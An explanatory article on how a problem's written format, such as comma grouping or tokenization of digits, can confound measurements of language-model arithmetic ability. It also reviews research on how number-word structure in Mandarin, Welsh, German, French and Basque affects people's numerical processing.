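# Representation format as a confound in measuring AI capabilities

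## What a representation confound is

A language model's score on a test depends on both the problems and how they are written. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) found that two OpenAI models from 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both solved addition problems more often when the numbers had commas. For example, 8302080 + 3529456 would be written as 8,302,080 + 3,529,456, which doesn't change the answer.

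The *representation format* of a problem is its written or encoded form, as distinct from its content. A *format effect* is a difference in score between two formats of the same problem. A *representation confound* occurs when a tester mistakes a format effect for a difference in the ability that the test should measure. For example, somebody who saw only GPT-3.5's scores on numbers written without commas might conclude that it was weak at addition, when the low scores were at least partly due to the punctuation.

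Psychologists have long had a similar worry about people, because the languages in which they learn arithmetic differ in how regular their number words are. Language models add a further complication, because a separate program recodes every text before the model receives it.

### How text reaches a model

That software is the *tokenizer*. It cuts text into *tokens*, chunks that the model receives as single units. Each token in the tokenizer's vocabulary has an ID number, which the model uses to look up a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the token in all later computation. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of "dogs". One tokenizer may cut it into "dog" and "s", so the model can reuse what it has learned about "dog". Another may have "dogs" as a single token, with a vector that has no built-in connection to the singular. The vocabularies of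 the fourteen tokenizers in the study range from 259 tokens to more than 256,000.

Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, which began in 1994 as a way of compressing data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it for translation systems, which had a fixed vocabulary and could not handle words outside it. The procedure starts with single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats until it has made a set number of merges.

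Their demonstration program runs on a text containing "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The pair "e" and "s" occurs nine times, and no pair is more frequent, so the first merge makes "es". The second makes "est", and the third adds an end-of-word marker to it. The next two make "lo" and "low", which occur seven times each. After these five merges, the vocabulary contains "low" and the ending "est", so the program can split "lowest", which is not in the text, into those two tokens. A tokenizer splits new text by applying its merges in the order it learned them.

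Merging by frequency works well for words, whose frequent pieces often mean something. It works less well for numbers, because the frequency of a digit string has little to do with place value. Singh and Strouse note that in the tokenizer of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, 710 has its own token but 711 does not. The tokenizer can therefore split two numbers of the same length in different places. Many developers have since added a rule that splits digits in a regular way before merging starts, so there are now three common ways to tokenize numbers.

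| Treatment of digits | What happens to 8302080 | Models that use or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular chunks, left to the merges | Depends on which digit strings were frequent | GPT-3, Gopher, the first OLMo |
| Single digits | 8 · 3 · 0 · 2 · 0 · 8 · 0 | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Qwen3 |
| Chunks of three from the left | 830 · 208 · 0 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |

Several of these models are now only of historical interest, but developers still tokenize numbers in different ways. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models split numbers into single digits, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. According to the counts in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), the number 100 takes up one token in Llama-3, three in Gemma and Qwen,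 and four in Mistral and Phi, where a token for a leading space comes first.

Each way of splitting numbers into tokens has drawbacks. Longer chunks make sequences shorter, so they take less compute to process, and Singh and Strouse guess that this was OpenAI's motive. But longer chunks also add about a thousand tokens that a model has to learn separately. Altıntaş and colleagues remark that grouping digits in threes may suit quantities. It suits dates less well, since GPT-4's rule splits the year 2026 into 202 and 6.

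Counting the threes from the left can also misalign the chunks of a question with those of its answer. In the opening sum, the first chunk of 8302080 is 830, which represents ten-thousands. The answer has one more digit, so its default tokenization (the way the tokenizer normally cuts it) is 118 · 315 · 36, and its first chunk represents hundred-thousands. Commas prevent this misalignment because the vocabularies of these two models contain no token that mixes digits with commas. Each comma forces a cut, so 8,302,080 is split into 8, 302 and 080, with the commas in between. This is *right-to-left grouping*, in which the chunks start from the last digit and match thousands and millions.

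The way a model splits up numbers does not always affect results. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) examined how models compare measurements in different units. It found the same main patterns in Qwen3, which splits numbers mostly into single digits, and Olmo3, which splits them mainly into groups of three. The format of the units did have an effect, as accuracy tended to be higher with full unit names than with abbreviations.

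### Same information, different work

Joining 830, 208 and 0 gives back the original number exactly, so the cut has lost no information, but it may have changed how much work it takes to use the number. Larkin and Simon (1987) drew this distinction in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, a study of how people solve problems in physics and geometry. Two representations are *informationally equivalent* if a solver can infer from either one all the information in the other. *Computational equivalence*, which is much harder to achieve, also requires that any inference the solver can make easily and quickly from one can be made easily and quickly from the other.

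Numerals are the standard example. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and anyone who knows the rules can convert between them. But decimal shows the tens and units directly, while binary shows the powers of two. It is easy to see that 1000 is a power of ten in decimal, but the digits of 64 don't show that it is a power of two unless it is written in binary, as 1000000. Adding in Roman numerals is manageable, but multiplying XXXVII by XXIV without converting them first is laborious.

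Diagrams differ from sentences in a similar way. A geometry problem may state that a line crosses two parallel lines without mentioning the eight angles this creates. A drawing shows all eight, so a student can pick out the pair needed for the next step of the proof.

How easy a representation is to use depends on who or what is using it. Larkin and Simon insisted that a comparison of representations has to cover the operations the solver performs as well as the marks on the page. They observed that someone who reads Russian fluently in Cyrillic letters and English in Roman ones will struggle with Russian in Roman letters, despite knowing both the language and the alphabet. Physics students who have not learned to draw inferences from diagrams gain little from them. A language model acquires its operations in training, so a format that is rare in the training text may be hard for the model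 even if it looks simple to a person.

Mathematical elegance is also a poor guide to which format is easier. In *The Role of Number Notation*, Krajcsi and Szabó (2012) compared people on artificial sign-value and place-value notations. In sign-value notations, such as Roman numerals, each sign has a fixed value and the reader adds the values up. These were easier to process than the place-value kind, which includes standard digits and is usually considered superior. Roman numerals are still poor for multiplication, so researchers have to measure which format is easier for a given task and solver.

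Informational equivalence is also worth checking. The tokenizer of T5, a 2020 Google model, cannot represent curly braces, which many programming languages need, so two different pieces of code can reach the model as the same input. A failure on such code is not due to difficulty, because the input lacks information that no amount of skill could recover.

### Constructs, reliability and irrelevant difficulty

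Whether a format effect misleads people depends on what they think the score means. Psychologists and educational testers call the ability or trait that a test is meant to measure a *construct*. A tester can measure a person's height directly, but mathematical skill is a theoretical quantity that the tester has to infer from answers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the capabilities of language models the same way. *Construct validity* is the body of evidence that a score supports people's interpretation of it.

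*Reliability* is the narrower question of whether scores are consistent. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) distinguishes several forms. Test–retest reliability is consistency when the same test is repeated. Parallel-forms reliability is consistency across versions of a test that have the same meaning but differ in wording or layout. Low reliability limits validity, because a measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its own reliability. If reliability is 0.40, the highest possible correlation is about 0.63.

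A format effect is a failure of parallel-forms reliability, so a tester who uses only one form cannot detect it, even by repeating the test. A model set to choose the most probable token at every step will give nearly the same answer to 8302080 + 3529456 each time, right or wrong, so its score will be stable. A stable score can still be invalid. Lin compares it to a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which rises to its maximum reading and stays there.

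The usual name for this problem, *construct-irrelevant variance*, comes from the psychologist Samuel Messick. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) defines it as variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. One form, irrelevant difficulty, makes scores too low for some test-takers, as when a test of subject knowledge demands so much reading that poor readers fail questions whose content they know. The other, irrelevant easiness, makes scores too high. The format may contain a clue to the answer, or some test-takers may already know the material well, as when a musician has practised the piece used in a sight-reading test.

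Representation confounds belong in this category, and they can also make a model look either less or more capable than it is. Splitting numbers awkwardly can hide a model's ability to add. Testing only in the most familiar notation can make a narrow skill look general. This second error gets less attention, perhaps because people see no reason to question a high score.

Messick called the question of what counts as irrelevant tricky and contentious. His example was skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge but a proper part of "mathematical power", a broader construct for which American mathematics teachers had set standards. The purpose of the test also matters. The reading load is not a flaw in a test meant to predict performance in a job that requires reading. Similarly, trouble with numbers that lack commas can confound a test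 of whether a model has a procedure for addition, but it is relevant to whether the model can process a spreadsheet full of such numbers.

### An illustration with two probabilities

A toy model makes the problem easier to see. It is an illustration, and no one has fitted it to data. Let *r* be the chance that a model reads the format of a problem correctly, and let *c* be the chance that it solves the problem once it has read it. Suppose also that a misread problem always ends in a wrong answer. Then

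score = r × c.

Suppose a model's score is r × c, where r is the share of questions it reads correctly and c is the share of those it then calculates correctly. A score of 0.72 could come from a model with r = 0.8 and c = 0.9, which is good at arithmetic but has some trouble with the notation. It could also come from a model with r = 1 and c = 0.72, which reads the notation perfectly but is mediocre at arithmetic. Any value of c between 0.72 and 1 gives the same score if r = 0.72/c. A single score gives one equation with two unknowns, and asking more questions in the same format only measures the 0.72 more precisely.

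The confound can also distort rankings. Suppose model A has r = 0.8 and c = 0.9, and model B has r = 1 and c = 0.75. B scores 0.75 and A scores 0.72, although A is better at solving the problems it has read correctly. If the two models have different tokenizers, a leaderboard that uses a single format will never show this.

Testing a model in a second format helps separate r, the chance that it reads a problem correctly, from c, the chance that it then solves it, provided c is the same in both formats. Suppose model A scores 0.72 on sums without commas and 0.90 on the same sums with commas. Each score is r times c, so dividing one by the other cancels c, and the ratio of 0.8 is the ratio of the two reading chances. Since r cannot exceed 1, c must be at least 0.90. The gap in percentage points is less informative because it shrinks along with c. A model with the same two reading chances but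 a c of only 0.2 would score 0.16 and 0.20, and a tester might dismiss the four-point gap as noise.

The condition is that format affects only reading. Without this condition, the same two scores could also mean that the model reads both formats perfectly but adds less accurately when there are no commas, so that c itself falls from 0.90 to 0.72. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is correct.

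Psychologists have had the same dispute about people. In 1982 Gonzalez and Kolers asked people to check simple additions in standard digits or Roman numerals, and took the results as support for the idea that mental operations depend on the symbols used to present a problem. In *Notational Constraints and Number Processing*, Noël and Seron (1992) suggested that some Roman numerals may take longer to read than others, so reading alone could explain the results. In the terms of the toy model, Gonzalez and Kolers attributed the effect to c, but Noël and Seron thought r could account for it.

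There is some reason to doubt the assumption for tokens. A model that receives single digits could in principle add column by column, while one that receives three-digit chunks would have to produce the sums of three-digit numbers and carry between chunks. If models do anything like this, the tokenizer changes the calculation as well as the reading. The formula still helps keep the two explanations apart, but estimating r and c from a pair of scores requires further evidence.

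Some of that evidence can come from testing the reading separately. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems with a scoring rule), Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) recommend that designers measure side skills on their own. For benchmarks with a strict format, they advise testing the model on the format alone and allowing retries. For the opening sum, a tester could have the model copy out each number with commas in the right places and use the share of correct copies as a rough estimate of r. The estimate would be rough because a model might copy a number correctly and still treat its first chunk as the wrong power of ten when adding.

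### Input, working and scoring

The toy model fits best when format affects the *input*, the text as the model receives it. Examples include how the tokenizer splits the text, the choice of numerals, the notation of a formula and the language of the question.

Format can also affect the steps a model writes before it answers. Singh and Strouse used examples in the prompt to get a model to repeat each sum with commas before solving it. Accuracy rose nearly to the level reached when the sums already had commas. Having the model put commas in its answer without repeating the sum helped much less. So the model could convert the numbers into a format it handled better, but it didn't benefit from this ability until the prompt led it to write the conversion down.

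Larkin and Simon deliberately set such translation aside, although they noted that it is one way to solve a problem in a poor representation. It is hard to set aside with language models, because a model with room to write at length may first restate the problem in a different format and do the arithmetic in that one. A tester who demands a bare answer removes that option and may make the input format matter more. Two laboratories could give the same question to the same model and get format effects of different sizes only because one of them allowed more working.

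*Scoring* comes last, after the model has produced its answer, so a format can lower the score here without changing anything the model did. Suppose the answer key has 11831536 and the model writes 11,831,536. A program that compares the two strings character by character will mark the answer wrong unless it is set to ignore commas. Exact matching is the most common metric in the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed. 81.3% used it at least in part, and 40.7% used nothing else. About a fifth of the benchmarks also required a structured output such as JSON, a strict layout for data, which can be a challenge in its own right. In the toy model, the scorer adds a third factor. If it accepts only 95% of correct answers, the 0.72 becomes 0.684, and the lost points can't be distinguished from a lack of ability by looking at the score.

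Scoring formats may affect which benchmarks seem to measure the same thing. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked how closely the benchmarks agreed in ranking the models. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a design feature, such as task structure or score format, agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept, such as reasoning. Existing benchmarks differ in many ways at once, so these correlations cannot isolate format as the cause.

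A common remedy is to average over many tests. The simplest statistical model of test scores is x = Lf + e, where x is the set of scores, f is the underlying factors that several tests share, L is the weight of each factor in each test, and e is whatever is specific to a single test. Averaging reduces e, but if every test uses the same answer format, skill with that format is part of f and remains in the average even when more tests of the same kind are added.

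## Comparing people who speak different number languages

Children in China, Wales and Germany all learn to write forty-two as 42, but their words for it have different structures. Maria and Richard Edgeworth suggested in 1798 that irregular number words put English children at a disadvantage in arithmetic. The idea is hard to test because people who speak different languages usually differ in schooling, parenting and attitudes to mathematics too. Comparisons between language models have the same weakness, since two models with different tokenizers usually differ in many other ways.

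### Transparent and inverted number words

*Base transparency* is how clearly number words show the base-10 structure. *Inversion* means naming the units before the tens. The table gives four numbers in five languages, with literal translations where they help.

| | Mandarin | Welsh | English | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | shí èr (ten two) | un deg dau (one ten two) | twelve | zwölf | douze |
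| 24 | èr shí sì (two ten four) | dau ddeg pedwar (two ten four) | twenty-four | vierundzwanzig (four-and-twenty) | vingt-quatre |
| 42 | sì shí èr (four ten two) | pedwar deg dau (four ten two) | forty-two | zweiundvierzig (two-and-forty) | quarante-deux |
| 92 | jiǔ shí èr (nine ten two) | naw deg dau (nine ten two) | ninety-two | zweiundneunzig (two-and-ninety) | quatre-vingt-douze (four-twenty-twelve) |

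A child who knows the Mandarin words for one to ten can work out the word for every number up to 99. An English-speaking child has to learn "eleven" and "twelve" separately, and then learn that both "-teen" and "-ty" stand for ten. Welsh has a regular set of number words, which schools in Wales use for arithmetic, and an older, irregular set. In French the tens are about as opaque as in English up to 69, but 70 is "sixty-ten" and the numbers from 80 to 99 build on "four-twenty".

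English also inverts some numbers, such as "fourteen", which puts the four first. From 20 upwards it follows the order of the digits, while German keeps the units first up to 99.

Mandarin number words differ from English ones in that they name the base and follow one rule without exceptions. *The cognitive processing of numerical bases* (Göbel, Inglis and Bahnmueller, 2025), a review of this research, points out that evidence from natural languages cannot separate the benefits of these two features.

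### Counting and building numbers from blocks

The best-known evidence for an effect of transparency comes from *Preschool Origins of Cross-National Differences in Mathematical Competence* (Miller, Smith and colleagues, 1995), which compared Chinese and American children aged three to five. The two groups counted equally well up to 10. Differences appeared between 10 and 20 and were largest above 12. Four- and five-year-olds in China could generally count to about 40, while Americans of the same age barely reached 15 and needed another year to catch up.

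The gap opened where the number words start to differ. If Chinese children were just getting more practice with numbers, they might also be ahead below 10, although counting to 10 may be too easy at that age to separate the groups. Miller and colleagues also found no difference in counting small sets of objects or solving simple numerical problems, so the advantage was specific to reciting the number words rather than general to early mathematics.

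Researchers also studied whether transparent number words help children understand place value, the principle that a digit's value depends on its position. Irene Miura and colleagues gave first graders single blocks and bars of ten, and asked them to build two-digit numbers. Children in Japan and Korea tended to build 42 from four tens and two ones, while children in France, Sweden and the United States tended to line up 42 single blocks (Education Week, 1993). Miura's group took this as a sign that the Japanese and Korean children thought of numbers in tens.

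Both constructions are correct, however, and a child who counts out 42 single blocks may not realise that the tester would prefer tens blocks. Saxton and Towse (1998), in *Linguistic relativity*, tested this with 93 English-speaking and 50 Japanese-speaking children aged six and seven. When the practice trials included a demonstration of the tens blocks, the difference between the groups disappeared. The original gap may therefore have partly reflected how the children understood the task. Language could still have an effect, since Japanese-speaking children might be quicker to think of tens without a hint, but that is a smaller claim than saying that English speakers lack the concept.

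Turkish is a useful case because its number words are fairly transparent and Turkey is not in East Asia. Olkun, Reçber and colleagues used the blocks task there and concluded, in *Turkish Children's Cognitive Representation of Number*, that language may have only a minimal effect on learning mathematics. They also noted that Turkish pupils rank very low in international tests. The ranking alone is weak evidence, because transparent words could help a little where other things hold pupils back, but it does show that transparent words are not enough to produce high scores.

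### Rival explanations for the East Asian advantage

Pupils in China, Japan and Korea regularly outperform Western pupils in international comparisons of mathematics. Number words may explain some of the gap, but parents in these countries also tend to teach their children more arithmetic at home, and schools and families emphasize mathematics more.

Defenders of the language explanation reply that some differences appear very early. Göbel and colleagues note that researchers found gaps in place-value and addition skills before schools taught either topic. This counts against schooling as the whole explanation, but not against teaching at home, which also starts before school.

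*Transparent number-naming system gives only limited advantage for preschooler's numerical development* (Lê and Noël, 2020) tried to reduce these differences by comparing children in Vietnam and French-speaking Belgium. Vietnamese number words work like Mandarin ones, so 11 is "ten-one". The study had 104 children from each country, aged three and a half to five and a half, with similar reasoning scores and similarly educated parents, and it excluded children who took extra mathematics courses. The Vietnamese children were better at basic counting, but not at any of the other seven tasks, which included counting on from a given number, handing over a requested number of objects, comparing spoken numbers and simple addition. Even the counting advantage may not come from the number words, because Vietnamese parents did slightly more number activities with their children, and such activities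 also seemed to help with counting.

Languages also differ in ways unrelated to base 10. Lê and Noël describe earlier research in which Mandarin-speaking children learned what "one" means three to six months later than English-speaking children. The researchers attributed this to Mandarin grammar, which doesn't mark singular and plural. So a comparison of Mandarin with English may combine a feature that helps children with one that slows them down.

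Dowker and Li (2019), in *English and Chinese Children’s Performance on Numerical Tasks*, tested 35 seven-year-olds in Oxford and 40 children of about the same age in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong children did significantly better on a standard arithmetic test. They were also faster at comparing two-digit numbers and placing numbers on a line, but not significantly more accurate. This is closer to the opposite of what we would expect if transparent number words raised arithmetic scores by giving children a clearer sense of tens and units, since the comparison and number-line tasks test that sense directly.

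### Different languages in the same school system

Wales allows a cleaner comparison because its schools share a mathematics curriculum, but about 20% of pupils attend schools that teach in Welsh and the rest attend schools that teach in English. In *Does the transparency of the counting system affect children's numerical abilities?*, Dowker and Roberts (2015) compared 20 pupils from a Welsh-medium school with 20 from two English-medium schools. The children, who were about six and a half years old, took a written arithmetic test, read numbers aloud, wrote dictated numbers, and marked where numbers belonged on a 10 cm line.

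The groups did not differ in arithmetic or in *transcoding* (converting between spoken and written numbers), where a match between words and digits ought to help most directly. When placing numbers over 20 on a line from 0 to 100, the Welsh-medium pupils were off by 14.67 mm on average and the English-medium pupils by 21.09 mm. One millimetre represents one unit, so the gap is about six units. For numbers under 20, the groups did not differ.

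This result calls for caution because the English-medium scores were much more spread out, with a standard deviation of 13.5 mm against 4.88 mm, so a few children with very large errors may have raised the average. Dowker and Roberts therefore also used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions without assuming a particular shape. The difference was not significant on this test (p = 0.172). However, the analysis of averages gave p = 0.003. Unlike the study's other two significant results, this one would remain significant after a strict correction for the nine age-adjusted comparisons of transcoding and number-line scores.

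The groups were also less alike than the design suggests. The Welsh-medium pupils were two months younger on average, which the analysis adjusted for. They all came from a single school, so a good teacher there could produce the same result. Thirteen of the 20 spoke English as their first language, which makes an effect of Welsh lessons more striking but also means that being bilingual could be responsible. Comparing groups of 20 can reliably detect only large differences, so the null result for arithmetic does not rule out a modest benefit. *Linguistic Influences on Mathematics* (Dowker and Nuerk, 2016) summarises an earlier Welsh study in which Welsh-medium pupils also had no overall advantage in arithmetic, although they were better at reading and comparing two-digit numbers.

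Schools in Hong Kong are similarly divided. Mark and Dowker (2015), in *Linguistic influence on mathematical development is specific rather than pervasive*, tested two groups of children there who spoke Cantonese at home. One group had mathematics lessons in Chinese and the other in English. A third group was made up of English-speaking pupils in Oxford. The last two columns of the table give average scores on the arithmetic questions of a British test.

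| Pupils | Home language | Language of lessons | Grades 1–2 | Grades 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | Chinese | Chinese | 11.95 | 22.24 |
| Hong Kong | Chinese | English | 11.81 | 18.69 |
| Oxford | English | English | 4.33 | 10.22 |

Among the younger children, the language of lessons made almost no difference within Hong Kong, but the Hong Kong and Oxford children taught in English were more than seven points apart. The Oxford children scored lower on a test of non-verbal reasoning, but the gap remained after Mark and Dowker adjusted for this. They found no difference between the schools in parents' help or extra classes, and the Oxford children liked mathematics more than the Hong Kong children did. The comparison doesn't completely remove the effect of language, because the Hong Kong pupils taught in English knew Chinese number words from home and may have used them silently.

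The older children in Chinese-medium lessons did score about three and a half points higher than those in English-medium lessons. This could be a delayed effect of the number words, or a difference between the two schools, since there was only one of each kind. Mark and Dowker mention that some parents may have chosen the English-medium school because they thought their child was weak at mathematics, although the authorities assign more than half of Hong Kong's primary pupils to schools centrally.

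Results on the other tasks were mixed. In their *Corrigendum* (2016), which corrected the abstract, Mark and Dowker reported that the Chinese-medium pupils were better at counting backwards but not at counting forwards or at place value. The samples were too small for pairwise tests of the counting results. The original article does report one place-value difference. Chinese-medium pupils made fewer mistakes when choosing the larger of two numbers in grades 1 and 2, but not in grades 3 and 4.

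### Errors that follow the words

Inversion allows a more specific test because it predicts which mistakes children will make as well as how many. A child who hears "vierundzwanzig" and writes the digits in the order they are spoken will write 42 instead of 24.

In *Intransparent German number words complicate transcoding*, Moeller, Zuber and colleagues (2015) dictated 67 numbers to 20 German and 20 Japanese first graders. The Japanese children lived in Germany but went to a Japanese school, spoke only Japanese at home and had not learned German numbers. They excluded one German child from the analysis because 24 of the child's 25 errors were missing answers. The German children made inversion errors on 8.6% of the numbers and the Japanese children on about 0.3%. Roughly a quarter of the German children's inversion errors extended the inversion to hundreds, as when a child hears "nine hundred"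 and writes 109. None of the Japanese children did this.

Japanese number words do not name every digit. The word for 217 is "two-hundred-ten-seven", without a "one" before the "ten", and the word for 207 leaves out the tens. The Japanese children made few mistakes, and most were of the kind these omissions make likely, such as writing 2007 for 207.

Other comparisons have found the same pattern. According to Göbel and colleagues, inversion accounts for up to half of the transcoding errors of children who speak languages such as German and Dutch. French-speaking children make different mistakes. Moeller and colleagues describe a study in which children in France wrote 97, which is "four-twenty-ten-seven" in their French, as 4217, 42017 or 8017. French-speaking Belgian children, who say "nonante" for 90, made fewer errors on such numbers.

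These error patterns are stronger evidence than a difference in averages. Better teaching, more practice or more ambitious parents could explain why one group makes fewer mistakes than another, but they don't easily explain why German children so often write the right digits in the wrong order, or why French children start 97 with a 4 and a 2. The errors also show what a child knows. A child who writes 42 for "vierundzwanzig" (24) has identified both digits but put them in the wrong order. The same reasoning can apply to a language model if its errors occur where we would expect them from the way its tokenizer splits numbers.

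The predicted error, simple inversion, accounts for only about a third of the gap between the German and Japanese children. The error categories reported by Moeller and colleagues add up to an error rate of about 28% for the German children and 5% for the Japanese. Some of the mixed errors also involved inversion, but the German children made more mistakes of every other kind too, including kinds that the number words of both languages are equally likely to cause. Moeller and colleagues suggest that inverted words may take up working memory and so cause other errors indirectly. Differences in teaching or support at home could also explain these errors.

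A link between inversion errors and later arithmetic also does not show how much harm inversion does. *Language influences on numerical development* (Klein, Bahnmueller and colleagues, 2013) reviews a study that followed German-speaking children from first to third grade. Those who made more inversion errors at the start made more mistakes in addition two years later, even after the researchers controlled for general ability and working memory. But all these children spoke German, so those who made more inversion errors may have had a weaker grasp of place value and might have struggled in any language.

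In 1951, when telephone numbers grew from five digits to six, Norway officially replaced its inverted number words above 20 with words that follow the written order. It did so because the Telegraph Agency had noticed that people made fewer errors when they said numbers in the order they wrote them. A before-and-after comparison of schoolchildren would have been valuable, but Göbel and colleagues say that the effect across generations is hard to quantify. The old words also remain in use, especially among older people.

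### Effects with written digits only

Dictation requires children to process number words, so the words' effect on the result is unsurprising. An effect on tasks in which people see only digits would be more surprising.

One such task is choosing the larger of two numbers. People are slower and make more errors when the larger number has the smaller units digit, as with 37 and 62, than when it has both the larger tens digit and the larger units digit, as with 32 and 57. This happens in languages with and without inversion, but Klein and colleagues report that the effect is larger in German speakers than in English-speaking adults or Italian-speaking children. One would expect this if German speakers give more weight to the units.

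Helmreich and colleagues tested two more detailed predictions on the number line, in a study that Klein and colleagues also describe. A child who confuses 28 with 82 will be 54 units off, but one who confuses 45 with 54 will be only nine off, so German-speaking children should do worse than Italian-speaking ones mainly on numbers whose digits differ greatly. They should also place 49 too far to the right, towards 94, and 51 too far to the left, towards 15. Both predictions were correct. The Italian-speaking children made the same kinds of error to a smaller extent, so inversion seems to increase a confusion that also exists without it.

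The evidence for other predictions is weaker. German speakers say 329 as "three-hundred-nine-and-twenty", so one might expect the units to interfere when they compare three-digit numbers. Klein and colleagues found that conflicting units slowed German-speaking third graders by about 20 milliseconds, a statistically significant effect, and did not significantly slow Italian-speaking ones. But the difference between the two groups was not significant, so the data do not establish that language mattered. Dowker and Nuerk mention another study, in which inversion affected how adults compare two-digit numbers but not three-digit ones.

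The results for multiplication are also hard to interpret. Kraut and Pixner (2022), in *Language does arithmetic*, asked 22 German-speaking and 24 Italian-speaking third graders to choose between a right and a wrong answer to problems such as 3 × 6. The groups did not differ significantly in overall speed. When the wrong answer came from the same multiplication table, sharing a tens digit with the right answer (12 instead of 24, when the answer is 18) slowed the Italian speakers by about half a second and the German speakers by only 0.06 seconds, which fits the idea that German speakers pay less attention to the tens. But when the wrong answer was not from the table, a shared tens digit slowed the German speakers by 0.43 seconds and the Italian speakers by 0.06. The idea doesn't predict this reversal, and the sample was small.

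The largest recent test is *Language-dependency of the left-digit effect in number line estimation* by Sixtus, Lonnemann and colleagues (2026). They asked 80 English-speaking, 78 German-speaking and 76 Mandarin-speaking adults to place numbers on a line from 0 to 100. Each number appeared for a fifth of a second, and nobody read it aloud. Their main preregistered prediction was that German speakers would place pairs such as 28 and 82 closer together than English speakers would, because German speakers would overestimate numbers with a large units digit and underestimate those with a small one.

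The average distances were almost identical, at 28.41 units for German speakers and 28.38 for English speakers. Sixtus and colleagues then concluded that the measure was poor. The most informative pairs have one number near each end of the line, so a general tendency to squeeze numbers towards the middle or spread them towards the ends will change the distance, whatever language the person speaks.

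The researchers replaced their first analysis with one they had not preregistered. Within each group of ten, such as the forties, they measured how far a person's mark moved when the number went up by one. A perfectly accurate person would score 1. German speakers averaged 0.89, English speakers 0.80 and Mandarin speakers 0.66, the order that inversion would predict. The difference between German and English speakers was small, and it did not appear in a separate mathematical model of how much weight people gave to the units. Because the researchers chose this analysis after the first one ran into trouble, the result needs to be repeated with new participants.

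The Mandarin speakers were also the least accurate group overall, by about one unit, despite having the most transparent number words. Sixtus and colleagues had not expected this. They suggest that words such as "two ten nine" draw attention to the first digit, leading Mandarin speakers to neglect the units digit.

A second preregistered prediction was that English speakers would place 13 to 19 too high compared with 23 to 29, because English inverts the teens but not the twenties. They did, by more than one unit on average. But the Mandarin speakers, whom the researchers had added later, showed the same difference even though Mandarin inverts neither the teens nor the twenties. Sixtus and colleagues suggest that the teens might seem larger to Mandarin speakers because the first word of a Mandarin number falls from "ten" in 19 to "two" in 20. This is possible, but they proposed it only after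 seeing the result. Without the Mandarin group, the English result would have looked like clear confirmation that inversion was the cause.

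## Experiments that change the number system a person uses

Researchers can't choose which language a person grows up speaking, but they can change the problem for the same person. They can write a sum so that it fits the number words of one language and not another, test bilinguals in both their languages, or teach people a notation they have never seen.

Testing the same person with different number systems isolates format better than comparing different people, because much of what differs between people cancels out. Suppose good schooling makes someone 200 milliseconds faster at every sum. If that person solves two kinds of sum, subtracting one time from the other removes the 200 milliseconds. One kind may still be harder for everybody, so the researcher also needs a control group whose language gives no advantage on either kind.

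### Sums that match Basque number words

Basque speakers count in twenties. Their word for 35, "hogeita hamabost", means "twenty and fifteen". Colomé and colleagues, whose experiments Göbel and colleagues review, used this to construct pairs of sums with the same answer, such as 20 + 15, which matches the Basque word for 35, and 25 + 10, which does not. They presented all the sums in digits.

In the first experiment, 21 Basque-speaking and 21 Italian-speaking students said the answers aloud. The Basque speakers were faster on the matching sums, while the Italian speakers showed no significant difference. However, a Basque speaker could answer 20 + 15 just by reading out the two numbers. Few people are likely to have noticed this, since only one sum in nine was of this kind, but the second experiment ruled out reading aloud by having people type their answers.

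In that experiment, 24 Basque speakers and 24 Catalan speakers held down the space bar until they knew the answer. Catalan, like Italian, counts in tens. The Basque speakers were 62 milliseconds faster on sums like 20 + 15 than on sums like 25 + 10. The Catalan speakers were 38 milliseconds slower on sums like 20 + 15, but that difference was not significant.

Schooling does not easily explain this. Both groups had gone through the Spanish education system, and better teachers should have helped a group with both kinds of sum. A group that is slower overall may show larger differences between sums, but this would not reverse their direction. Schools would have had to teach Basque speakers to add 20 and 15 particularly well, but not 25 and 10.

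The statistical evidence is weaker than the design. The difference between the groups narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold when Colomé and colleagues averaged over people (p < 0.06), but met it when they averaged over sums (p < 0.02). A third kind of sum, with the smaller number first, gave a clearer result. People usually take longer on such sums, and the Catalan speakers were 211 milliseconds slower on 15 + 20 than on 25 + 10. The Basque speakers were only 65 milliseconds slower, perhaps because they still benefited from seeing the two parts of their word for 35.

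### Bilinguals in Luxembourg

Luxembourg's schools teach arithmetic in German first and switch to French in seventh grade. German number words follow base 10 throughout, but French ones change their structure at 70. In *The relation between language and arithmetic in bilinguals*, Van Rinsveld, Brunner and colleagues (2015) gave sums in both languages to 193 people, from seventh graders to young adults. They saw some sums in digits, heard others, and answered all of them aloud.

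When bilingual participants heard two-digit sums, they got 34% wrong in French and 22% in German. This gap is weak evidence about the effect of number words, because the participants had learned arithmetic in German. Comparing small and large sums within each language is more informative. Accuracy fell significantly for sums over 70 in French, but not in German. Large numbers might be harder in a weaker language, so Van Rinsveld and colleagues repeated the analysis after putting the scores in the two languages on a common scale, and the difference remained.

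The kind of mistake also changed with the language. Participants more often got the tens wrong in German and the units wrong in French, in each case the part of the number that the language puts second. A difference in general ability can't explain this, since the same people made both kinds of mistake.

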